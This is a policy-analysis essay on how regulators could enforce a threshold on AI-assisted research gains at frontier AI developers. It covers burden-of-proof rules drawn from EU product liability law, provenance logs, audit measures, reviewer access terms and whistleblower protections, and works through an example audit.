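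People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than they should. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information tended to reveal it when it was favourable and withhold it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator that oversees a handful of developers, each reporting a few times a year, will get little such feedback. That is a reason to write the consequence of silence into the rule.

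### The effect on penalties

If missing proof counts against the developer, a much smaller penalty can deter misattribution. When regulators audited half of all accounts and could prove the true cause in a fifth of those audits, the break-even penalty was nine times C, the cost of crossing the threshold. If a false account instead fails 80% of audits because the developer cannot prove it, the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 40% and the break-even penalty falls to 1.5 times C. With C at $2 billion, the penalty falls from $18 billion to $3 billion.

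Reversing the burden also puts more of the risk on honest developers. If a developer under the limit could prove its account in nine audits out of ten, its expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 billion = $250 million, close to the $200 million it faced under the old burden and the larger penalty. If it could do so in only six out of ten, the expected loss would be $1 billion. A drafter should therefore find out how often honest developers could meet the burden before reversing it.

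### Presumptions in the EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out detailed presumptions for cases where one side holds most of the evidence. It governs compensation for people injured by defective products, explicitly including software, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Chambers points out that manufacturers typically know far more about how their products work than the people those products injure.

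By default, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive then makes this easier in several steps.

Once claimants have presented enough to make their claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

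The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.

The provision most relevant to AI covers cases that remain too hard to prove after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant both faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the disputed point is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

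The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted something similar in a 2017 ruling about a vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, according to Mondaq, a legal publishing site. The Court held that national courts could rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions to establish both a defect and its effects, even without scientific consensus.

An AI-assistance threshold could follow the same steps. If the pace of capability gains doubled while the developer was using AI heavily in research, it would be plausible that the threshold had been crossed, and the developer would have to disclose its evidence. If it refused, the regulator would presume that the threshold had been crossed. If it cooperated but the cause was still too complex to prove, the regulator would only have to show that a crossing was likely.

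Under the Directive, a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it already has. In the worked example, a developer that had never run the decisive experiment could cooperate fully and still leave the range at 5 to 12, so an AI rule should also require the rerun. If small-scale reruns narrowed the range to between 5 and 9, the chance of a crossing would be 75%. Most people would call that likely, so the presumption would apply and the developer would have to rebut it.

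The Directive doesn't put a number on "likely" or specify how strong a rebuttal must be, so courts in different countries may treat the same evidence differently. Kaplow notes that civil law systems express their standards as subjective belief, and that scholars disagree about how these compare with American standards. A rule for a handful of AI developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating percentages.

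### Objections to reversing the burden

In the example, the developer has to show that it would have gained at least 8 points without AI help, and a rerun can produce evidence for or against that claim. Developers could object that they can never show that AI played no part in a gain, because AI systems now write much of their code, but a threshold doesn't require them to show that.

Measurement error is still a difficulty because it makes the effective limit depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose reruns can measure the compute-only figure to within 3 points either way, with every value in that range equally likely. To be 90% sure that the true figure is at least 8, the developer needs an estimate of at least 10.4, which means an estimated AI contribution of no more than 7.6 points. If the regulator must instead be 90% sure of a crossing, it can act only when the estimated AI contribution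 is at least 12.4. The written limit is 10 in both cases, but the effective limits differ by almost 5 points. If reruns were accurate to within 1 point, the effective limits would be 9.2 and 10.8. A drafter who reverses the burden should check that the effective limit is the intended one, and could raise the written limit until measurement improves.

A second objection is that the rule would punish honest human breakthroughs. People designed the transformer in 2017, before AI systems could give them much help, and it brought large gains. Under such a presumption, regulators might have attributed those gains to AI until the developer proved otherwise. A developer with a similar breakthrough today could offer dated notes and early experiments as evidence, but it would still have to spend time and money defending a human discovery.

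How much this matters depends on what the presumption triggers. A review that takes a few weeks probably wouldn't make anyone abandon a promising idea. A halt might, and it would also deprive the public of whatever the discovery made possible. This suggests using the presumption only to start reviews. For a halt, the regulator should have to prove the cause, though the developer should still have to produce the evidence and carry out the reruns.

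Developers might also object that proof would expose their secrets, since the evidence would include training recipes that competitors and foreign governments want. But developers can prove something to a regulator without publishing it. The European Union's courts can order disclosure under the Directive while keeping trade secrets confidential, and Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily for outside reviews. Reviewers may see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They may publish their criticisms but not confidential details, such as a model's architecture or size.

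Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical concerns are manageable, since most frontier companies probably already understand the general technical measurements. They want companies to publish a breakdown of what drives their progress, including algorithms, data and compute, but they don't recommend requiring this by law, and they accept that some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication. They also describe a trusted AI system that could reduce the risk further by inspecting sensitive files, reporting only whether the developer had kept to an agreement, and then erasing its memory. They warn that such tools are immature and that a developer might manipulate the inspecting system. For now, confidential review by people is more practical, although each additional person who sees a recipe could leak it.

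Small developers have the strongest complaint about having to prove the cause. If proof costs $5 million, a frontier company will barely notice, but a start-up with a budget of $20 million would spend a quarter of it. Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must supply risk analyses should try not to burden smaller ones unnecessarily. Under Hay and Spier's cost comparison, with the costs used earlier, the regulator should have the burden if the chance of a crossing is below one in seven, which is probably true for most developers far from the frontier.

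A size exemption gives large companies a reason to move research into small affiliates. The European Union anticipated a similar problem in the Directive, which counts a company's partner and linked companies towards its size. Under the Directive, a small company that supplies a defective software component can enforce a contract in which the manufacturer gave up its right to recover losses from the supplier. This protection doesn't change what the small company owes an injured person, or who has to prove what. An AI rule could be more generous to small developers and still count affiliates in the same way.

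### Safe harbours and partial credit

Under a safe harbour, a developer would owe no penalty if its account later proved wrong, provided it had run the required reruns, given both recipes the same tuning budget and reported every result. In the worked example, the developer reports a compute-only range of 5 to 7 and the review starts, but the developer faces no penalty. It is better off than if it had avoided the experiment and risked a penalty of 1.5 times C.

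A more generous safe harbour would also return the burden of proof to the regulator. Suppose a careful rerun gives a compute-only range of 7 to 11. The regulator could not show that a crossing was more likely than not, so no review would start. That would spare developers who are under the limit, but a quarter of those with such a range would be over it. If the consequences of error justify a review at a 9% chance, they clearly justify one at 25%. The safe harbour should therefore protect developers from the penalty but not from the review.

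The burden of proof should also depend on what the developer did, not on the number it obtained. If every developer that reported an AI contribution below 8 points were protected, companies would aim to report just under 8. The European Union's Product Liability Directive is similarly one-sided about safety rules. Breaking a relevant rule creates a presumption that the product was defective, but following the rules is a defence only if doing so caused the defect.

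Partial credit helps a developer that can explain some of an unusual gain but not all of it. Suppose that in another year the gain is 18 points and the baseline is 7, so the presumption covers 11 points. The developer has good evidence that a new human idea would have added between 2 and 6 points without any AI help. If the developer must rebut the whole presumption or none of it, it loses because it hasn't explained all 11 points. With partial credit, the regulator subtracts the lower figure of 2, which leaves 9 points, too few to start a review. Using the lower figure also rewards better measurement, because narrowing the range to between 3 and 5 would raise the developer's credit to 3 points.

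The credit must cover only what the idea would have achieved without AI. Suppose removing the idea from the finished recipe lowers the total by 4 points, but the idea would have added only 0.5 to a recipe without AI-found methods. Subtracting 4 would credit the human idea with all the points that it and the AI-found methods produced together, and would bring the total down from 11 to 7. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 10.5, so the review goes ahead.

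Crediting the lower end of each range can be unfair when people had several good ideas. Five ideas that each add between 0 and 4 points would get no credit, although together they probably add about 10. The developer should be allowed to test them together in a recipe that contains all the human ideas and none of the AI-found methods. The errors would partly cancel, and the developer would get credit for the lower end of the combined range.

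## Keeping records and auditing the account

Whoever bears the burden of proof will depend on records made during the work. Although a developer can rerun last year's recipe in December, it can't rely on its researchers' memories to establish who first suggested a change to the training data in March. By December they will have discussed hundreds of ideas with AI systems, and few will reliably remember whether a given idea was theirs or the AI's.

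### What to record

A provenance record is an entry, made at the time of a change, that shows where the change came from and what happened to it afterwards. Under an AI-assistance threshold, every change to the training recipe, data or supporting code needs one. The entry below is an invented example.

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Research agent running model C, March 3; full instruction and reply attached | Shows who or what had the idea, and how much of it the instruction already contained |
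| Earlier human work | Team note of February 20 names the problem but no method | Shows how close people already were |
| Experiments | 31 runs, 28 of them failures, with the compute for each | Helps an auditor estimate how long people would have needed alone |
| Measured effect | 0.4 points, give or take 0.2, against a named baseline recipe | Puts a size on the gain before anyone adds up the year |
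| Alterations | An engineer's rewrite of March 9, with both versions | Allows a test with and without the engineer's contribution |
| First use | The model that staff began using on May 2 | Places the gain in a reporting period |

An AI agent can get through 28 failed runs in two days that might have taken a human team two months. Staff may be tempted to leave these failures out of the records, which would hide the time the AI saved.

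A frontier developer makes thousands of changes, so a rule could require full entries only for those with a measured effect above, say, 0.1 points. Smaller changes would still need a line naming the proposer. A hundred changes of 0.05 points each could add up to 5 points, half the limit in the worked example. An auditor can remove the AI-proposed ones together only if the records identify them.

Chan and colleagues point out that people and AI systems often write different parts of the same output, and cite a standard that the software company Cursor has proposed for labelling AI-generated code. Such labels are useful, but they show only who typed the code. The record should also include the researcher's conversation with the AI system, because the researcher may have dictated the method to the system or typed out a method that the system had explained.

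The developer should also be unable to alter the log later. Its software can compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's entries and send it to the regulator without revealing their contents. If anyone later changes an entry, the fingerprint will no longer match. Someone could still write a false entry on the day, but they would have to do it before knowing whether the year would end near the limit.

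### Anthropic's plan to log its research

Anthropic has announced a similar plan under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It intends to keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities", which AI would search for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's public constitution for its models. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of safety goals, gives January 1, 2027 as the target date. The policy describes such goals as ambitious targets on which the company will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

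Anthropic has published almost nothing about its progress on the logs. Its May roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has the same wording and date as October's version, and none of the twelve updates listed by October 19 concerns the logs. This is only weak evidence of delay, because Anthropic also posted no progress report on a different goal, finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, before completing it almost three months early, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

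Anthropic now digitally signs all text that passes through its models internally, as part of a prototype for checking that an output came from a particular model. The system has already detected one rare, harmless fault. The company built it to detect tampering, but an auditor could also use it to date ideas. If a signed output from March contains a training method and the first human note of it dates from April, the AI system probably produced it first. The lack of such an output would support a claim of human origin only if staff had used no AI tools outside the signed system.

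Anthropic does not list attribution among the uses of its logs, so the logs may omit things an attribution audit needs, such as failed experiments and researchers' early notes. A developer will also drop checks that no longer serve its own purposes. Anthropic stopped routinely comparing a sample of its later-stage training data with its constitution because the comparison found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a sensible reason to stop a safety check, but a regulator might want the same sample traced to find out which models wrote it.

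About seven weeks before the logs were due, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. Unless logging started early, anyone who wants to work out what caused the company's gains in 2026 will have to piece the evidence together from ordinary code histories, chat logs and experiment files.

### Five measures to set beside the log

An auditor can compare the log with figures that other parts of the company collect. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, five of which are directly relevant to attribution. None of the five gives the AI-attributable gain in index points, but a false account of causes is likely to conflict with at least one of them.

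| Measure | What it shows | How a developer could shade it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Hours saved and speed-up, by task and team | Ask leading questions, or poll teams that use AI little | Researcher time |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Who supplied the options and advice | Leave awkward decisions off the list | Lists of what AI systems may do without approval |
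| Researcher time | A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI | File the review of AI code under "debugging" | Compute used by internal agents |
| Use of compute | How much goes to running AI systems inside the company | File research agents under "experiments" | Researcher time and signed outputs |
| Capital share of spending | Compute costs as a share of all R&D spending | Move staff costs in or out of the R&D budget | Headcount, tax filings and suppliers' bills |

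**Staff surveys** can err in either direction even when nobody slants their answers. People impressed by a new tool overstate its benefit, while people who have grown used to a tool expect more of it and understate its benefit. Chan and colleagues also warn that staff may stop counting an automated task as part of their job. A researcher who once spent ten hours a week cleaning data, and now spends none, may not think to mention those hours. Records of researchers' time would still show the drop. METR's objections to the wording of Anthropic's February survey are a reason to have an outsider write the questions.

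**High-stakes decisions** include launching a training run and dividing compute among teams. The proposed survey covers what the AI system contributed to these decisions, how crucial its involvement was, and what oversight people exercised. The company chooses which decisions to include, so an auditor should compare its choices with its permission lists, which state what AI systems may do with and without human review. Those lists can also be misleading, since a company may grant exceptions freely or approve requests with little review.

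Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens measures how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift from doing primary research to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation, though a change in company priorities could produce a similar pattern.

**Compute and capital share** are most useful together. Suppose a developer's R&D spending rises from $10 billion one year to $20 billion the next, and the part spent on compute rises from $6 billion to $14 billion. Its capital share rises from 60% to 70%, which could mean that AI systems have taken over research work or that the company paid for one very large training run. If research agents used 5% of the compute budget in the first year and 25% in the second, spending on them rose from $0.3 billion to $3.5 billion, nearly twelvefold, and a claim that AI contributed no more than before would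 be hard to believe. If the agents' share of compute stayed at 5%, the larger training run is the more likely explanation. The auditor should also ask how much work the agents did, because more efficient models can do twice as much on the same chips.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or run the surveys themselves. They recommend that governments build confidential systems for reporting several of the measures, including AI's part in major decisions, the use of compute and the capital share. Most of the measures lag behind events, which matters less in an audit of last year's gain than in a warning system.

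### Comparing what different audiences hear

Investors tend to reward a company for automating its research, whereas an AI-assistance threshold would penalise the company for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. Because securities law punishes material misstatements, a regulator can treat such filings as a fairly serious source.

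| Anthropic's statement | Period | Where | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude made more than 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | October filing for investors | Code |
| Claude led 26% of AI R&D work | August 2026 | September post | Tasks |
| AI help had not yet doubled the pace of research | Up to July 15, 2026 | August risk report | Speed |

The public saw the first figure in blunter form, for example in LeMagIT's headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). A reader who saw only that headline might think AI accounted for nine tenths of Anthropic's progress. All three statements can be true because they measure different things.

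Suppose a project would take ten weeks without AI. People would spend four weeks writing and checking code, and six weeks choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them. If AI writes nearly all the code and makes that part ten times faster, the four weeks shrink to 0.4 and the whole project takes 6.4 weeks, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing and checking code took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The AI system might still lead only a quarter of the project's tasks, if a person decided each step of the rest while the system typed.

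Some of the code may also have little to do with capability. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes raise Claude's share of the code but may have added nothing to the next model's score.

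An auditor should ask for all three figures for the same month, teams and list of tasks, and have people regrade a random sample of the tasks that Claude models graded for the 26% figure. The auditor should then work out what must be true for the three figures to be consistent. In the ten-week example, people must spend most of their time on something AI does not speed up, which job queues and time records can confirm. If those records show that projects now wait only two weeks for chips and decisions, the developer needs another explanation for its low estimate of acceleration.

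Different figures for AI's share of research contradict each other only if they use the same measure and cover the same period. If a developer told investors that AI led 60% of its research in August, and told a regulator that AI led 20% of that month's research by the same definition, at least one statement would be false. One officer should therefore sign a statement reconciling every public figure on research automation with those in the report to the regulator, and file it with that report.

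### Reviewers' terms of access

Reviewers can check a private account only on terms the company agrees to. For its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR received a private supplement that included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for acceleration, and the questions from the staff survey. In an appendix, METR explains that a mutual nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the text before publication and redact sensitive information, and that METR could tell readers if Anthropic redacted anything. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication.

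Anthropic used neither power. METR published its finding that the report's evidence was inadequate, along with two versions of the review, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto obvious. This counts in the company's favour. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and readers can't tell when this has happened. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

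The terms of other reviews have varied. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR also stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, nothing withheld was important to its conclusions. It is worth requiring such a statement by rule, so that readers know whether the withheld material matters.

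Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from the formal reviews in its policy, and looks for reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on companies like itself. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Mowshowitz reports that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. Under a statute, the regulator should choose the reviewer, pay from a levy on developers, and let the reviewer draw its own samples from the log. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

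### Staff who report a false account

Employees may know that a log entry is false even when no reviewer would suspect it. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report breaches to more than one possible recipient, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees see each unredacted risk report, so a false claim about what caused a capability gain would have many informed readers. These are the company's own promises, and it can change them.

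California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

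The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had recommended a ban on lying about compliance so that existing whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations of law, would apply. This matters for attribution because the person who sees someone alter a log will often be a training engineer rather than a member of the risk staff, and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to the authorities of suspected violations of state or federal law.

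Both routes are weak against shading. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer that picks the most favourable of three defensible accounting methods can probably claim the exemption. The act also doesn't require provenance records. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) found that early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of research automation, and that evidence about this automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A law that sets an AI-assistance threshold should therefore make it an offence to falsify a provenance record, and should protect anyone who reports falsification, including contractors.

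### When records are missing

Suppose that in a later year, removing every change marked as AI-proposed lowers the model's score by 8 points. Six other changes have no record of who proposed them, and removing those as well lowers it by another 3. AI's contribution is between 8 and 11 points. If the regulator had to prove the origin of the six changes, the developer would gain from having lost the records. If unrecorded changes count as AI-proposed, the total is 11 and a review starts.

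American wage law has a similar rule. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed pay for time that their employer had not properly recorded. The Supreme Court held that they needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of that time, and did not have to prove that anyone had hidden anything. The employer, which had the duty to keep the records, then had to supply precise figures or show that the estimate was unreasonable.

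Courts are more cautious about electronic evidence lost in litigation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost files were unfavourable only after finding that the party who lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. This stricter rule suits a fine for a false account, while the wage rule is adequate for a review, where nobody is accused of anything.

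The developer should be able to rebut the inference in the usual way, with dated notes or early experiments. If a server failure erased one week's entries for every team, the auditor could reasonably assume that AI systems proposed the same share of changes that week as in the weeks before and after. The daily fingerprints also help here, because they prove that entries once existed.

A small developer could lose badly under this rule just by being disorganised, so the duty to keep full records should apply only to large developers. Anthropic (2026), in a framework for policymakers, proposes covering developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Companies of that size already track compute closely to control costs, and they track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. The main new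 expense would be storing conversations and failed experiments in searchable form.

### An audit of the worked example

In the worked example, the model gained 18 points and the limit is 10. Suppose the developer reports 6 points from compute, 7 from staff and 5 from AI systems. The 7 staff points are based on 200 proposals that a person approved. An auditor should start with the steps that take little effort, because they may settle the case or show where to look in the step that takes the most.

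| Step | Work | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the gain | Run last year's and this year's models on the same tests | $0.2 million |
| Trace the log | Follow 40 of the 200 proposals, chosen at random, back to their origin | $0.2 million |
| Compare other evidence | Check time, compute and spending, and reconcile public statements | $0.1 million |
| Test the reviewers | Interview them and plant faulty proposals | $0.3 million |
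| Rerun the recipe | Remove the AI-proposed changes in training runs of several sizes | $5 million |

These illustrative costs assume specialists at $2,500 a day and reruns that use 1% of the compute in a $500 million training run. The total of $5.8 million is about 0.3% of the assumed $2 billion cost of crossing the threshold.

The tests confirm the 18-point gain. A gain of 10 points or less would normally have ended the audit there, because AI could not have contributed more than the whole gain. The auditor then finds that all 40 sampled proposals started with an AI system. If 14 of the 200 proposals had come from people, a random sample of 40 would have missed all 14 only about once in 25 tries, so few of the proposals can have come from people. Other evidence shows that spending on research agents rose much faster than spending on staff, which fits the log better than it fits the developer's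 account. The auditor can skip the test of the reviewers unless the developer claims that they reshaped the proposals.

The number of proposals does not show how many points they were worth, so the auditor still needs the reruns. Extrapolating the reruns to full size gives an estimated gain of 5 to 7 points without the AI-proposed changes. AI therefore contributed 11 to 13 points, and the review starts.

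Even with perfect records, an auditor could not be sure how much the staff would have achieved without AI. The reruns remove the AI-found methods without replacing them, but without AI the staff would have spent the year trying their own ideas. If they had found methods worth 3 points, the gain without AI would have been about 9 points, and AI's contribution would fall from 12 to 9, which is under the limit. The log of failed experiments helps an auditor judge how likely that was.

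When a researcher and an AI system develop an idea over forty messages, each correcting the other, two careful readers of the complete transcript may still disagree about whose idea it was. The log also wouldn't show why the developer credited the 7 points to staff. Unless somebody wrote the reason down, a policy team that sincerely regards approval as authorship would leave the same entries as one that chose the label to stay under the threshold of 10.
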